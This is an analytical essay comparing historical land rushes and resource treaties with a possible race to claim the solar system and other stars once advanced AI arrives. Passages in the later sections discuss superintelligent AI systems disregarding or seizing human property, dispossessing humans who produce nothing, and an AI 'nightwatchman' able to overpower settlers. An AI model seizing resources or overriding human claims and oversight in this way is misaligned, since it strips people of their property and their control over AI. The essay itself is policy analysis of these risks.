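| Grabs ahead of announced limits | Disputed: claims made before the Berlin Conference | No: the date opened the land | Sometimes: at the Phoenix Islands, but not off New England | Likely, mostly on paper |

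The forecast of a rush depends heavily on resources suddenly coming within reach, but by past standards a change over decades counts as sudden. Europeans had quinine for a generation before they partitioned Africa, and the partition took about twenty years. If AI opened up the solar system over two or three decades, that would be about as abrupt. The forecast would be wrong if AI sped up laboratory research but left factories and rockets much as they are.

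### Ore, paper and galaxies

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body, but a 2015 American law allows citizens to extract water and minerals from space for profit. Jordan Stone notes in *3 stages of competition for the long term future* that the Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx missions brought back asteroid material, and that few people objected when the missions' operators treated it as their own. He also thinks it is currently legal to build collectors around the Sun.

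Under these rules nobody owns the asteroid, but whoever digs out the ore keeps it. A mining company is therefore closer to a fishing crew than to an Oklahoma settler. The rule rewards whoever starts work first, but it should do less damage than it does at sea because ore, unlike fish, doesn't reproduce, so hasty mining can't reduce future growth.

Inexpensive claims to places in orbit already exist in the form of filings with no real satellite behind them, known as "paper satellites". Phenomenal World (2026) traces the practice of turning such claims into recognised rights back to Intelsat, the international satellite system founded in 1964. Its founders presented it as open to every nation, but American priorities shaped it from the start.

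Claims that take little effort to make have no force farther out in space. In an online argument about owning space, one reader half-seriously claimed the undiscovered galaxy whose centre lies exactly 2,204,545,130 light years from Earth. He gained nothing, because no government has agreed to honour such claims. If governments began to accept announcements about asteroids or stars, as the colonial powers once accepted treaties with African rulers, those announcements would work like the £1 stake, and everyone would have a reason to make them at once.

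People may also grab things now because they expect the division of wealth to become permanent. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* criticises the ending of *AI 2040*, in which people can sell their shares of space and the rich buy up galaxies. The essay argues that if people believe their wealth will be fixed when advanced AI arrives, each does best to take reckless bets and to fight any safety measure that delays a payoff. It cites jokes about escaping "the permanent underclass" as an early sign. Jokes are weak evidence, and the surge in fishing at the Phoenix Islands is better, because those crews had something to lose, as AI investors do.

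But a tuna boat can reach new waters in days, while a mining company needs years to build a spacecraft. An early grab for space would therefore mostly involve things people can accumulate quickly, such as filings and company shares, and could even involve people themselves. The essay suggests sharing out the first 1,000 light years now and each later shell through some future competition or civic process. A reader objected that people could win the later rounds by cloning themselves, and the essay's writer answered that a person's clones could count as one claimant. Foresight Institute's workshop summary, *Space Development Property Rights Legal Considerations*, raises the same problem about a dividend paid to everybody from public resources. The authorities would have to count everyone at once, or some people would have children or migrate to collect more.

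### No one to drive out

As far as anyone knows, nobody lives on the asteroids or around other stars, so a rush there would have no equivalent of the hostages in the Congo or the forged Kiowa agreement. This is the most important moral difference from the rushes in Africa and Oklahoma, where the people already on the land suffered most.

Other people could still lose by being shut out. Wild's 2018 essay *The Scramble for Space* reports that African countries spent about $185 million on civil space programmes in 2014, less than half of one per cent of the world's $42.4 billion, while the United States alone spent $19.2 billion. She expects the spacefaring states to hold another Berlin Conference, this time over the solar system. She repeats the mistaken belief that the delegates in Berlin shared out Africa, but this doesn't undermine her argument, which depends on what it costs to get a foothold.

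The venture capital firm a16z counts only 14 organisations that launched more than one orbital-class rocket in 2025. Six were Chinese, four American and four from the rest of the world. The Ploughshares Monitor's *Freedom in outer space at risk* (2025) warns that, without clear rules, military superiority may decide who can reach space.

Excluding people from space resources is a smaller wrong than dispossessing them, because they keep what they already have. It is also easier to put right, since a government can pay a dividend to a country with no rockets but can't give back a destroyed village. This holds only while the excluded can defend what they own on Earth, and a power with most of the solar system's energy might be able to take it from them.

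Settlers in space could also harm outsiders in ways that no colonist could in 1885. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a scenario in which a settlement creates vast numbers of suffering digital minds, which its neighbours could not rescue if every star were easy to defend. Physicists have also not ruled out that settlers could trigger vacuum decay, a bubble of altered physics that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

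Stone supposes that one star system in a million might set off a disaster on that scale. With a million independent systems, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent, and with a billion it is practically certain. He is about 60 per cent sure that risks of this kind are real, and he thinks effective altruists, the community he writes for, usually put the probability at about 25 per cent. The argument depends on unsettled physics, but if it is right, the number of independent settlements matters more than how fast they spread.

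### Plenty of room

Governments can compete for territory even when it is vast, as they did in Africa. By Labouchere's count, Britain had hardly any settlers in its new African territory, yet it went on claiming more. Abundance did calm people down in Oklahoma, where most of the land in the 1892 opening went unclaimed. The settlers there wanted farms and lost interest in dry land. The governments claiming African territory wanted an advantage over one another, so they considered even a decaying fort on the Nile worth having.

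In space, companies that want metal would have thousands of asteroids to choose from and little reason to hurry to a poor one, but they would compete for the few good positions, such as orbits close to the Sun. Governments would have the older motive of claiming resources before their rivals do. *How to Make the Future Better* mentions the seizure of unowned resources in the solar system as a reason space governance could matter.

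*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* adds a more personal reason to want an enormous share. People soon tire of bigger houses, but a longer life takes more energy, and the energy available to a person grows roughly in proportion to the matter they control. Someone with 1,000 galaxies might live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. If people value each extra year equally, half the stars would not be enough for them. But few people today make serious sacrifices even for their ninetieth year, so it is a big assumption that they would value each year equally.

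### One runner far ahead

The comparison with past rushes fails if one country or company could move faster than all its rivals. It would then have a monopoly, and by the calculation for the £100 plot, little of the prize would be wasted.

A reader of Stone's article calculated that an industrial colony of a billion kilograms would have to grow about 14 orders of magnitude to take apart Mercury. That would take some 47 doublings, or about four years if the colony doubled every month. At that speed a year's delay would be fatal, so the reader expected every power with the technology to start at almost the same time.

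Stone thinks a pioneer might hide its start, because collectors a few millimetres thick would be almost invisible edge-on and an asteroid on the far side of the Sun is out of sight from Earth. He gives this only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and not for long. Another reader was more doubtful, comparing the gap between today's asteroid-mining plans and a self-building factory in space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. Closing that gap quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could keep secret.

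These objections make a sudden, secret monopoly look unlikely, but a monopoly could still form slowly and in the open. An essay in The Space Review argues that this is already happening, as the companies that launch large fleets of satellites come to dominate rocket capacity, regulation and orbits.

A monopoly would mostly move the competition earlier rather than end it. If everyone expects a single winner, rivals will race to be that winner, competing over chips, AI systems and rockets instead of asteroids. Haddock makes a similar point about governments competing for the power to auction land.

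### Minutes and light years

Within the solar system, distance is a weak reason to think no law could hold in space, though it is often given. Light takes about eight minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth and about four hours to reach Neptune, whereas Uganda in 1893 was a three-month walk from the coast. A court on Earth could learn of a stolen asteroid the same day. Its officers might need months or years to get there, but Victorian governments enforced some claims despite similar delays.

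The cost of travel may matter more than the distance. The economist David Friedman said, in a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute, that cheap travel would keep the space economy closely tied to Earth's, while expensive travel would let it develop independently. Miners who sell to Earth have much more reason to obey its courts than miners who are self-sufficient.

Between stars, punishment comes too late to deter cheating. Forethought imagines Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy, each of whom agrees to use some resources in the way that the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl finds out two million years later, having kept his side all that time. Much shorter delays would also spoil such a deal. With the fish war's discount factor of 0.9, a penalty four years away keeps about two-thirds of its force, while one a hundred years away keeps less than 0.003 per cent.

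Where courts can't reach, defence might protect owners instead. An attacker a hundred light years away can't know what defences its target will have by the time its weapons arrive, and must wait another century to learn whether the weapons worked. That would protect a star's owner against theft, but it wouldn't protect anybody against what the owner did in its own star system.

Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry an AI "nightwatchman" able to overpower anyone in the new colony. It would stop settlers from seizing other people's stars, breaking rules against wasteful racing, building weapons that could destroy the universe or creating suffering on a huge scale. It would let no probe leave without a copy of itself, and it could enforce contracts between distant stars if both sides asked. The 1994 convention on pollock fishing in the Bering Sea similarly required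 an observer on each boat, although an observer can only report what the crew does.

Forethought itself raises most of the proposal's obvious dangers. A bad code could last forever. Identical nightwatchmen would all share any flaw, while varied designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Forethought says it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the machines would enforce only the narrow code, and nobody can give such guarantees today.

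### Advisers that do not sleep

European diplomats in the 1880s worked with bad maps and slow mail, and some acted on mistaken fears, as Germany apparently did when it sent Nachtigal to West Africa. AI advisers could read every treaty, test thousands of possible bargains and answer within minutes. That would solve part of the problem MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, in which negotiators don't speed up along with events.

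If the powers are in a game of trust, better information could be enough to stop a race. In a prisoner's dilemma they need a binding promise, which an AI might be able to make more convincingly than a minister. On his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan points out that developers can record an AI's training data and examine all of its artificial neurons. A rival could in principle inspect an AI that was going to carry out an agreement. Today's methods for reading those neurons are far too crude to rely on when a planet is at stake.

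AI systems may not automatically give good advice on hard questions either. In a reply about *AI 2040*, one of its writers says that people should mostly hand such questions to AI systems by that stage, but agrees that making the systems philosophically competent may be very difficult and may not happen by default. Each side's adviser would also be good at finding ways to win, so better advice might not bring quicker agreement, just as better lawyers have not always brought quicker settlements.

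### Would ownership survive superintelligence?

The comparison holds only if a claim made by a person or a state would still mean something after AI became far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Some writers expect shareholders in AI companies to be able to trade their shares for moons and galaxies, but critics think this is absurd.

Critics argue that ownership is a database entry that holds only because somebody powerful enforces it. A superintelligence would be more powerful than any government, so it could ignore the database, much as the Spanish ignored the Aztecs' title to their gold. Several AI systems might respect one another's property because fighting would be costly, but that gives them no reason to respect ours, just as people build roads without regard to the territories dogs mark. *Dos Capital* raises a milder doubt, asking why anyone should expect property rights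 to hold indefinitely on the scale of galaxies when they are not so secure on Earth.

Defenders of property argue, among other things, that the present order will continue. If developers succeed in making AI that obeys the law and the company's instructions, most of the people in charge during the change will benefit from the present order and have little time to invent another. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) points out that property rights, free contract and democratic government survived the Industrial Revolution, electrification and the atomic age, and helped people find work that nobody could have foreseen. That record is less reassuring than it looks, because coal miners' descendants could become ultrasound technicians only while employers still needed people.

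Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, makes an argument that does not depend on human labour. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he proposes giving property rights to AI systems that have lasting goals of their own, so they would have something to lose if property became insecure. He argues that the other 49 American states could amend the constitution and divide up Alaska's wealth, perhaps a trillion dollars, but don't because each would wonder whether it was next. He also cites the roughly 80 per cent fall in industrial output that followed the Bolsheviks' seizure of land and factories after 1917.

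Filan replies that Alaskans resemble other Americans and do useful work, while humans in this future might do none. The AI systems could agree to dispossess whoever produces nothing and leave everyone else alone. Assadi answers that every AI system expects to become obsolete as better ones appear. It would then be in the humans' position, so it has a reason to protect those who produce nothing. This argument holds only if AI keeps improving and older systems can't be upgraded. Assadi adds that if older systems can be upgraded, perhaps people can be too.

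The disagreement is over whether the weaker side can still hurt the stronger one. The biologist John Maynard Smith showed how respect for ownership can arise without anyone to enforce it. Suppose two evenly matched animals meet over a territory, where getting the territory scores 2 and losing a fight scores −4. If both always fight, each averages −1. If every animal instead fights when it was there first and retreats when it was not, each gets the territory half the time and averages 1. Among such animals, one that always fights gets 2 when it is first and averages −1 when it is second. Its overall average is 0.5, so it does worse than the rest.

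But if one animal can win every fight and loses only 0.1 by fighting, it gets 2 when it arrives first and 1.9 when it arrives second, so it has no reason to respect another animal's territory. Assadi thinks humans could still do real damage, as insurgents often have against stronger armies. Filan answers that AI systems might be much better at security.

Oklahoma counts against Assadi's mechanism. The United States protected the settlers' titles in the same decades that it took most of the reservation land, and most settlers did not conclude that their own land would be next. A society can protect the property of some people, and keep good order among them, while taking the property of others. What happened to human owners in the future would depend on which group they were in.

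If the sceptics are right, a human claim to Mars will be worthless. That would not prevent a rush, because contenders act on what they expect a claim to be worth. But they would do better to race for control of the AI systems than for land.

### Does racing bring settlement too early?

Robin Hanson's 1998 model predicts a wasteful interstellar frontier, but he has been more cautious about the waste on real frontiers. In an online exchange, a reader told him that a professor of property economics had taught that the Homestead Acts caused a lot of waste by setting off a race for land. The reader thought this was the standard view and that the land race was the closest parallel to unowned space.

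Hanson agreed that racing brings people too early, but said that the unpaid help early settlers give to later ones pushes toward settling too late. He said economists agree that both effects exist but struggle to weigh them, so it can be hard to know whether settlers came too early or too late. The reader accepted that he might have mistaken his professor's opinion for a consensus.

In the £100 plot example, whether the racers are early, late or on time depends on how much the neighbours gain. If the neighbours gain £3 a year, the racers' date, year 23, is the best one for the district. If they gain only £1, the best date is year 46, when the yield reaches £4, so the racers are 23 years early. If they gain £4, the best date is today, and the racers are 23 years late. A historian would need to know what a road or a nearby school was worth to people in 1889 to tell whether that year's rush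 was early, late or on time.

The reader then asked whether the verdict on space was equally unclear. Hanson thought it was clearer. His model of settling the stars involves little innovation or infrastructure, so the race does seem to bring settlement too fast. Property rights could not easily prevent this, because the enforcers would arrive too late.

His answer is convincing for distant stars, where a colony does little for the next one. The solar system looks more like Oklahoma, because early arrivals could help later ones. The first company to make fuel on an asteroid would show that it can be done and might sell fuel to those who followed. It might also harm them by crowding the best orbits or shading their collectors, which a farmer seldom did to his neighbours. Forethought, writing about interstellar racing, calls the likely size of the waste "pretty unclear", and nearer the Sun it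 is also unclear whether racing would be wasteful on balance.

Neither side of the exchange accounted for mistakes. A homesteader who planted the wrong crop could plant another the next spring. If settlers commit a galaxy to a way of life that they later regret, they may be unable to change it, and the loss from starting early is then greater than the interest on £100.

### Rushes that people remember

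Africa, Oklahoma and the whaling grounds are well-known cases because people rushed for them, so they cannot show how often a rush follows when a resource comes within reach. Wild predicts another scramble from a single past one, and many comparisons between space and the American West have the same problem.

Studying only rushes also makes it hard to judge what causes them. Suppose that 100 resources became reachable over two centuries. Visible rivals were present for 80 of them, and 16 of those 80 saw a rush. Of the 20 without visible rivals, 2 saw one. Rivals therefore raised the chance of a rush from 10 per cent to 20. But a historian who studied only the 18 rushes would find rivals in 16 of them, or 89 per cent, and might conclude that rivals make a rush nearly certain. These figures are invented, but nothing in the history of the three rushes could show that the true ones are different.

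A fair sample would include every resource that a new machine, a price rise or a change in the law brought within reach in some period, whether or not a rush followed. It would therefore include places that rivals left alone, such as Antarctica. The researcher would also need to define a rush beforehand, for instance as claims covering half of the resource within ten years and before any use. Ideally, the person recording whether there were rivals, cheap claims or announced limits would not know how each case had ended.

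Such a list would be hard to compile. Reporters travelled to Guthrie to describe the crowd, but they had no reason to visit places where no crowd had formed. It is also unclear what counts as one case. The partition of Africa could be counted as a single rush or as 107 separate borders, and the borders were not independent, since a claim on one river prompted a claim on the next.

Each of the three rushes included places that drew little interest, and these can serve as a check. Britain left the coast of South-West Africa mostly unclaimed until Germany showed an interest. Settlers ignored most of the Cheyenne and Arapaho land in 1892, and squid boats stayed away from the Atlantic canyons before the closure. These comparisons suggest that the presence of rivals and the quality of the resource both matter, but they are limited evidence because each comes from an episode already chosen for its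 drama.

Even a perfect list of cases might be too short to show whether visible rivals make a rush more likely. To tell a 20 per cent chance of a rush from a 10 per cent chance with reasonable confidence, a researcher would need roughly 200 cases with visible rivals and 200 without. With 50 of each, the expected gap of 10 rushes to 5 could easily be luck. There have probably not been 400 comparable cases, so a fair sample could confirm a very strong cause of rushes but would miss a moderate one.

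## Have rivals ever agreed to leave a resource unclaimed, and could they do so for space?

Antarctica is the best-known place that rivals have left alone, but several of them had claimed parts of it beforehand. By the 1950s Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway had each claimed part of the continent. Three of the claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula, where Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British landing party in 1952. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims, and Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* notes that each country kept its own "basis of claim".

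Governments agreed to stop claiming Antarctica. They have since made related agreements about outer space, the deep seabed and the middle of the Arctic Ocean.

### Frozen claims in Antarctica

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959: the seven claimants, the two superpowers, Belgium, Japan and South Africa. Article IV, as printed in the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), leaves existing claims unchanged. A country does not give up its own claim by signing, or accept a claim it rejects. While the treaty is in force, nothing done in Antarctica can support or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

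Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty removes the reward for arriving early. A country that built a base in 1970 has no better title than one that built in 2020. In 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base so that her son would be born there. Under Article IV the birth does not strengthen Argentina's claim, so the flight suggests that some officials did not expect the freeze on claims to last.

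Governments still had a reason to build stations under the Antarctic Treaty, though a weaker one. Countries that joined later can vote at the treaty's meetings only while they do substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a station. This competition led to research rather than new territorial claims.

When twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, nobody knew of an Antarctic mineral worth the cost of mining. The whales offshore were worth a great deal, and Article VI left every country's rights on the high seas untouched. Britain, Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union all signed while their fleets were racing one another for those whales, so they held back only from the resource that had little value.

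Any voting member of the Antarctic Treaty may send observers to inspect any station in Antarctica at any time. The Soviet Union accepted this while it was resisting similar inspections of its nuclear tests at home. Since June 1991, any voting member has been able to call a conference to review the treaty, though none has. Leaving the treaty is slow because a member could do so only if the conference approved an amendment by majority and the amendment had not taken force two years later. The member would then have to give another two years' notice.

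Governments became interested in Antarctic minerals after the oil price rises of the 1970s. In 1988 they agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Two oil spills followed in early 1989, one of them off the Antarctic Peninsula, and Australia and France refused to ratify the convention. In 1991 the Antarctic Treaty members signed a protocol in Madrid that bans mining altogether, and it took effect in 1998.

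The ban on mining in Antarctica does not expire in 2048, though many people believe it does. From that year, any voting member can call a review conference. Lifting the ban would require binding rules for mining to be in force, and all 26 countries that had a vote in 1991 would have to ratify the change. If a change won approval but was not in force three years later, a member could leave on two years' notice, so the earliest exit by this route is in the 2050s.

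### The ban on owning space

When the Outer Space Treaty took force in 1967, only the United States and the Soviet Union could send anything to the Moon, and neither knew who would land people there first. In *Is space a Global Common?*, Martinez and Johnson note that the idea of space as a shared domain gained support during this uncertainty. A ban on territorial claims meant that whichever superpower lost the race would not face a Moon claimed by the other. Both also gave up little by accepting the ban, since nobody could make money from the Moon at the time.

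Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, space is "not subject to national appropriation", whether by claim, use or occupation. Martinez and Johnson interpret this article much as lawyers interpret Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty. A government may land, build and stay, but doing so does not make it the owner. They also argue that nobody owns space under the Outer Space Treaty, not even humanity jointly, and that every state is free to explore and use it.

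The treaty doesn't mention mining, so its members disagree about whether a company can own what it digs up. According to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, an essay that argues for keeping space in common, lawyers until recently took Article II to rule out private ownership too, because private titles need a state to guarantee them. The United States holds that the freedom to use space in Article I includes a right to extract minerals. The US delegation told a UN working group that not all states agree, according to The Space Review.

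Governments tried to settle the question in the 1979 Moon Agreement, which calls the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". Its members promised to create an international regime for mining when mining was "about to become feasible", but they never did. Martinez and Johnson count 17 members since Saudi Arabia left in 2024, and the United States, Russia and China never ratified it. Martinez and Johnson also cite research by Pic and colleagues showing that richer countries' space agreements refer to a commons less often.

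National laws have filled the gap. A 2015 American law lets companies own what they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. An American executive order of April 2020 rejected the idea that space is a global commons. Later that year the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for exploring the Moon, and about sixty countries had signed by early 2026. The Accords treat extraction as compatible with Article II of the Outer Space Treaty and endorse every UN space treaty except the Moon Agreement. China and Russia are planning a rival lunar base with its own framework.

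The Accords also provide for "safety zones", areas around a mine or base where others should coordinate with the operator before they enter. The zones are temporary and supposed to respect free access. But sites with both ice and nearly constant sunlight are scarce on the Moon, and a zone around one of them could keep rivals out about as well as a claim would. A country declares a zone by giving notice, as the Berlin powers did when they claimed new land on the African coast.

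No court or agency would settle a dispute over such a zone. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step* (2023), a claimant would have no legal system to use against a trespasser in space. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, proposes regular meetings where the treaty's members could agree on how to interpret it. Their guidance would not amend the treaty, so governments would not have to ratify it, and it would not need the United States Senate's approval. But a government that disliked the guidance could ignore it more easily than a treaty.

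A member can leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice. *Property and sovereignty in space* raises the possibility that a country could withdraw to protect its settlers and then claim the land they occupy.

### Licences for the deep seabed

The seabed agreement was meant to share out a resource, not leave it unclaimed. Lumps of manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt, called nodules, lie on the ocean floor several kilometres down. In the 1960s some writers expected them to make their owners rich. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, warned in 1967 that the most advanced countries would divide the seabed among themselves.

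The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea forbids claims to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and puts mining there under the International Seabed Authority. The Authority grants companies exploration contracts, receives their reports and can inspect their work. A company from a rich country has to survey an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority can reserve half of it for developing countries.

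Only a handful of industrial countries had companies that could mine the seabed, and several of them stayed out of the sharing regime. The United States, Britain and West Germany objected to rules that limited production and made companies share their technology. Metal prices then fell, and the prospect of commercial mining receded by decades. Most industrial countries joined after governments dropped the disputed rules in 1994, when the nodules seemed worth much less.

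The Authority now has about 170 members and has issued around thirty exploration contracts. It has spent more than a decade writing rules for commercial mining. In 2021 Nauru used a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish the rules, and the Authority missed the deadline.

The United States never joined the International Seabed Authority. A 1980 law lets its National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration license companies to mine the international seabed, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to speed up licensing. Within a week The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary to mine part of the Pacific. Other subsidiaries of the firm already held exploration contracts from the Authority in the same region. In January 2026 the agency began letting companies apply for exploration and mining rights together.

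An American permit excludes only other American companies unless foreign governments honour it. The Authority and China have objected that nobody may mine the international seabed without the Authority's approval. About forty governments, including some that sponsor exploration, have called for a pause or a ban on deep-sea mining.

### Fish that nobody had caught

Ice used to cover the central Arctic Ocean all year, so nobody could fish there. The ice is retreating, and in October 2018 ten parties agreed to keep their fishing boats out until they understood the ecosystem. Sevunts, in *U.S. ratifies moratorium on fishing in High Arctic seas*, lists the five coastal states, China, the European Union, Iceland, Japan and South Korea. The ten included nearly every party with both the boats and a reason to fish there.

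The preamble to the *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, reprinted by Fisheries and Oceans Canada, says that commercial fishing there was "unlikely to become viable" in the near future. Members may let their boats fish commercially only under rules that a regional fisheries body or the members themselves have adopted, so the agreement is not quite a ban. They run a joint research programme and meet at least every two years to consider whether the stocks could support a fishery. A member can also authorise small exploratory catches after telling the others and letting them comment.

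Under the Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement, each member polices its own boats. This is weaker than the Donut Hole convention, which puts an observer on every vessel. The agreement runs from June 2021 to June 2037, then renews for five years at a time unless a member objects. Any member can leave on six months' notice.

A single member can also block the opening of a fishery, because substantive decisions need consensus. A government that wants to fish but can't persuade the others can simply end the agreement. The Antarctic mining ban, by contrast, stays in place when governments disagree.

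| | How members check one another | How a member can leave | If members later can't agree on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | Observers can enter any station at any time | Only after a review conference, with years of delay | Mining stays banned |
| Outer space | Visits to bases on the Moon and other bodies, with notice and on a reciprocal basis | One year's notice | Everyone stays free to use space |
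| Deep seabed | The Authority supervises its contractors | One year's notice | An applicant can ask to mine before the rules are complete |
| Central Arctic | Shared data and regular meetings | Six months' notice, or an objection to renewal | No commercial fishing until the agreement ends, then open access |

### Restraint and reach

None of the four resources was worth taking when governments agreed to hold back, and none is clearly profitable yet. The long life of the Antarctic and space treaties is therefore weak evidence that governments would still hold back if taking the resources became profitable. Governments have had little incentive to abandon the Arctic agreement either.

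Restraint has weakened as profit has come closer. The United States began to push for seabed mining when it wanted metals for batteries and weapons, and space-mining laws appeared when start-ups began to promise asteroid ore. No government broke a treaty it had joined in either case. The United States had not joined the seabed regime, and in space it relied on an interpretation that the treaty's text does not rule out. The treaties' weak points seem to have been missing members and vague wording.

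Antarctic minerals are a partial exception, because the rules became stricter as interest in mining grew. But that interest was speculative, and no company had a mine there.

The fur seals of the Bering Sea are a better exception. Their skins were valuable, and crews were already killing them at sea. In 1911 Britain (acting for Canada), Japan, Russia and the United States agreed to stop hunting them there. The countries that owned the breeding islands compensated the others for stopping, and the United States gave Canada and Japan 15 per cent each of the skins it took on land. Hunting at sea had killed many nursing females, and many seals sank before a crew could reach them. Ending it eventually increased the harvest enough to compensate everyone. The herd grew several times over, and the agreement held until Japan left in 1941.

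Four parties could monitor one another and share a gain they could all measure. A division of space might also offer a measurable gain if the losses from racing were obvious, but limiting the number of parties would be harder. The Stimson Center counts 70 countries with space agencies, though only six major space powers.

### Consent before anyone leaves the solar system

In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, William MacAskill suggests two ways to prevent a grab for space. Governments could agree that the Outer Space Treaty already makes such a grab illegal. They could also prepare a fair method of allocating space in case that agreement fails because space becomes too valuable.

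In *How to Make the Future Better*, he proposes a clause for new space laws and treaties. Under it, nobody could travel beyond the solar system or claim anything there without international agreement, except perhaps on missions that inspectors had verified as scientific. He thinks an advocate could get the clause adopted without much resistance, because hardly anyone now has a stake in other stars.

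80,000 Hours gives another reason for optimism. Any one country is less likely than humanity to exist in the distant future, so it should care less about who owns distant stars. It could therefore vote for a generous rule to look cooperative without giving up much it cares about, though 80,000 Hours admits that this may not happen in practice.

The clause relies on nobody being able to take the resource yet, a condition that also helped the Arctic agreement. Governments would therefore give up little by adopting it now, but one that signed in 2027 might change its mind once it could launch a probe.

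It is also unclear what should happen if governments never agree. A reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a 2025 proposal for an AI that would keep the peace, raised this problem. Countries that fail to reach a deal on Earth can fall back on the property they already hold, but nobody holds property in another star system. If all 70 countries with space agencies had to consent, and each was 99 per cent likely to do so, the chance of unanimous consent would be only about one half.

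The Madrid protocol suggests a reply, which is for the agreement itself to forbid missions until governments settle on terms. As the earlier calculations showed, even a long deadlock would waste very little of the resources in distant galaxies. But this rule favours countries that are content to wait, so a country that expected to lead the race would have the most reason to reject the agreement or leave it.

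MacAskill also suggests limits that start only when a set condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. The trigger would need careful wording, because ordinary satellite services could bring the space economy close to it without anyone mining an asteroid. The Federation of American Scientists puts the space industry at $350 billion, already about 0.3 per cent of a world economy of some $110 trillion, and expects it to pass $1 trillion by 2040.

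Announcing the clause today should not cause a rush to claim other star systems, because nobody has a probe to send. The Phoenix Islands crews could fish harder during their sixteen months of notice because they already had boats. If governments waited until the first interstellar probes were nearly ready, the announcement could set off a similar rush, so the notice would have to be shorter than the time needed to finish a probe.

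A trigger has this problem because companies would know when they were approaching it. They would have a reason to claim what they could before the limit applied, or to keep their reported revenue just below the trigger.

The clause also leaves the Sun and the asteroids open. MacAskill proposes a separate promise not to seize them in the near term, and argues that it could hold because most leaders would dislike explosive growth and would soon notice if a rival cheated. Countries could also make and test this promise in small, repeated steps. One might pledge to build only so many power stations a year, keep to that limit and wait for the other to do the same. This works if a country gains little by cheating for one round, but a country whose collectors double every few months might gain too much in one round for later punishment to matter.

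### Shares agreed in advance

Governments could instead decide now who will own what in space. One version is the equal division among living people in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published as a recommendation, not a prediction. MacAskill lists questions that any version would have to settle, including whether future generations and digital people get a share, how many star systems to keep as nature reserves, and whether owners may create beings that suffer.

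Existing institutions offer models for the solar system. The philosopher James Schwartz has proposed giving states mining rights through a system modelled on the International Telecommunication Union, which registers satellite orbits. Ternier, in *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, tends to prefer the seabed approach, in which one authority regulates access and shares the benefits. That approach needs the strongest miners to accept the authority, and the United States has not joined the existing seabed authority and claims the right to license mining itself.

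Dividing space early depends on rivals not knowing who will win, as the 1967 treaty did. A government that might finish second has a reason to accept a guaranteed share. That reason weakens as one country pulls ahead, and American companies already launch most of what goes into space.

A treaty on space could lock in a mistake. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a hypothetical treaty in 1700 that gives England the whole Milky Way outside Earth and gives the other powers England's part of Canada. Few people today would honour it, because the signatories did not speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving away. People in 2300 might see a treaty signed in 2030 in much the same way.

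Supporters can reply that leaving the matter open also determines who gets the resources. MacAskill expects that, by default, whoever grabs a resource first will hold it indefinitely, which he calls "seizers keepers". He wants new institutions to expire unless members renew them, and cites the satellite system Intelsat, which began under interim agreements. Governments started negotiating permanent terms after five years, and the temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the system. Thomas Jefferson likewise wanted every law to lapse after 19 years, because he believed the earth belongs to the living.

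An expiry date is less useful for a galaxy than for a telephone satellite, because once settlers have left with title to a star, they may be too far away for anyone to revise that title.

Equal shares might not stay equal either. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in the early 1990s. Many people sold them cheaply, and within a few years a small group controlled much of the country's industry. If people could sell their galaxies, a small group might gain control of many of them permanently. Governments could ban the sale of shares, as many already do with pension rights and human organs. They would also have to ban thousand-year leases, which amount to sales, and these bans would prevent some exchanges that both sides wanted. A milder rule would be a waiting period before the first sale, which would give people time to learn what a galaxy was worth.

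*On Owning Galaxies* also argues that an AI that truly cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived.

Announcing a division could easily lead countries to compete for bargaining power or rush to enlarge their populations. Governments could prevent the population rush by basing shares on populations at a date before the announcement. No similar rule would prevent the competition for bargaining power, because a country that grows strong enough can demand a new treaty.

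### Release in stages

A compromise is to divide only part of space now. The *AI 2040* supplement raises the option of distributing 10 per cent of resources immediately, another 10 per cent in a century and another in a millennium. People could learn from the early rounds, and no single generation would control most of space.

If the intervals between rounds kept growing tenfold, the tenth round would come after ten billion years, by which time the expansion of the universe would have carried many galaxies out of reach. With ten rounds a century apart, expansion would carry away only a few thousand of some ten billion galaxies.

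Stages also give members a reason to comply, because a country that cheated in the first round could forfeit its share of the next nine, just as a fleet that cheats in the repeated fish war loses future catches. But this deters only patient governments. To a government that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, a galaxy due in a century is worth less than 1 per cent of a galaxy today, compared with about 37 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent.

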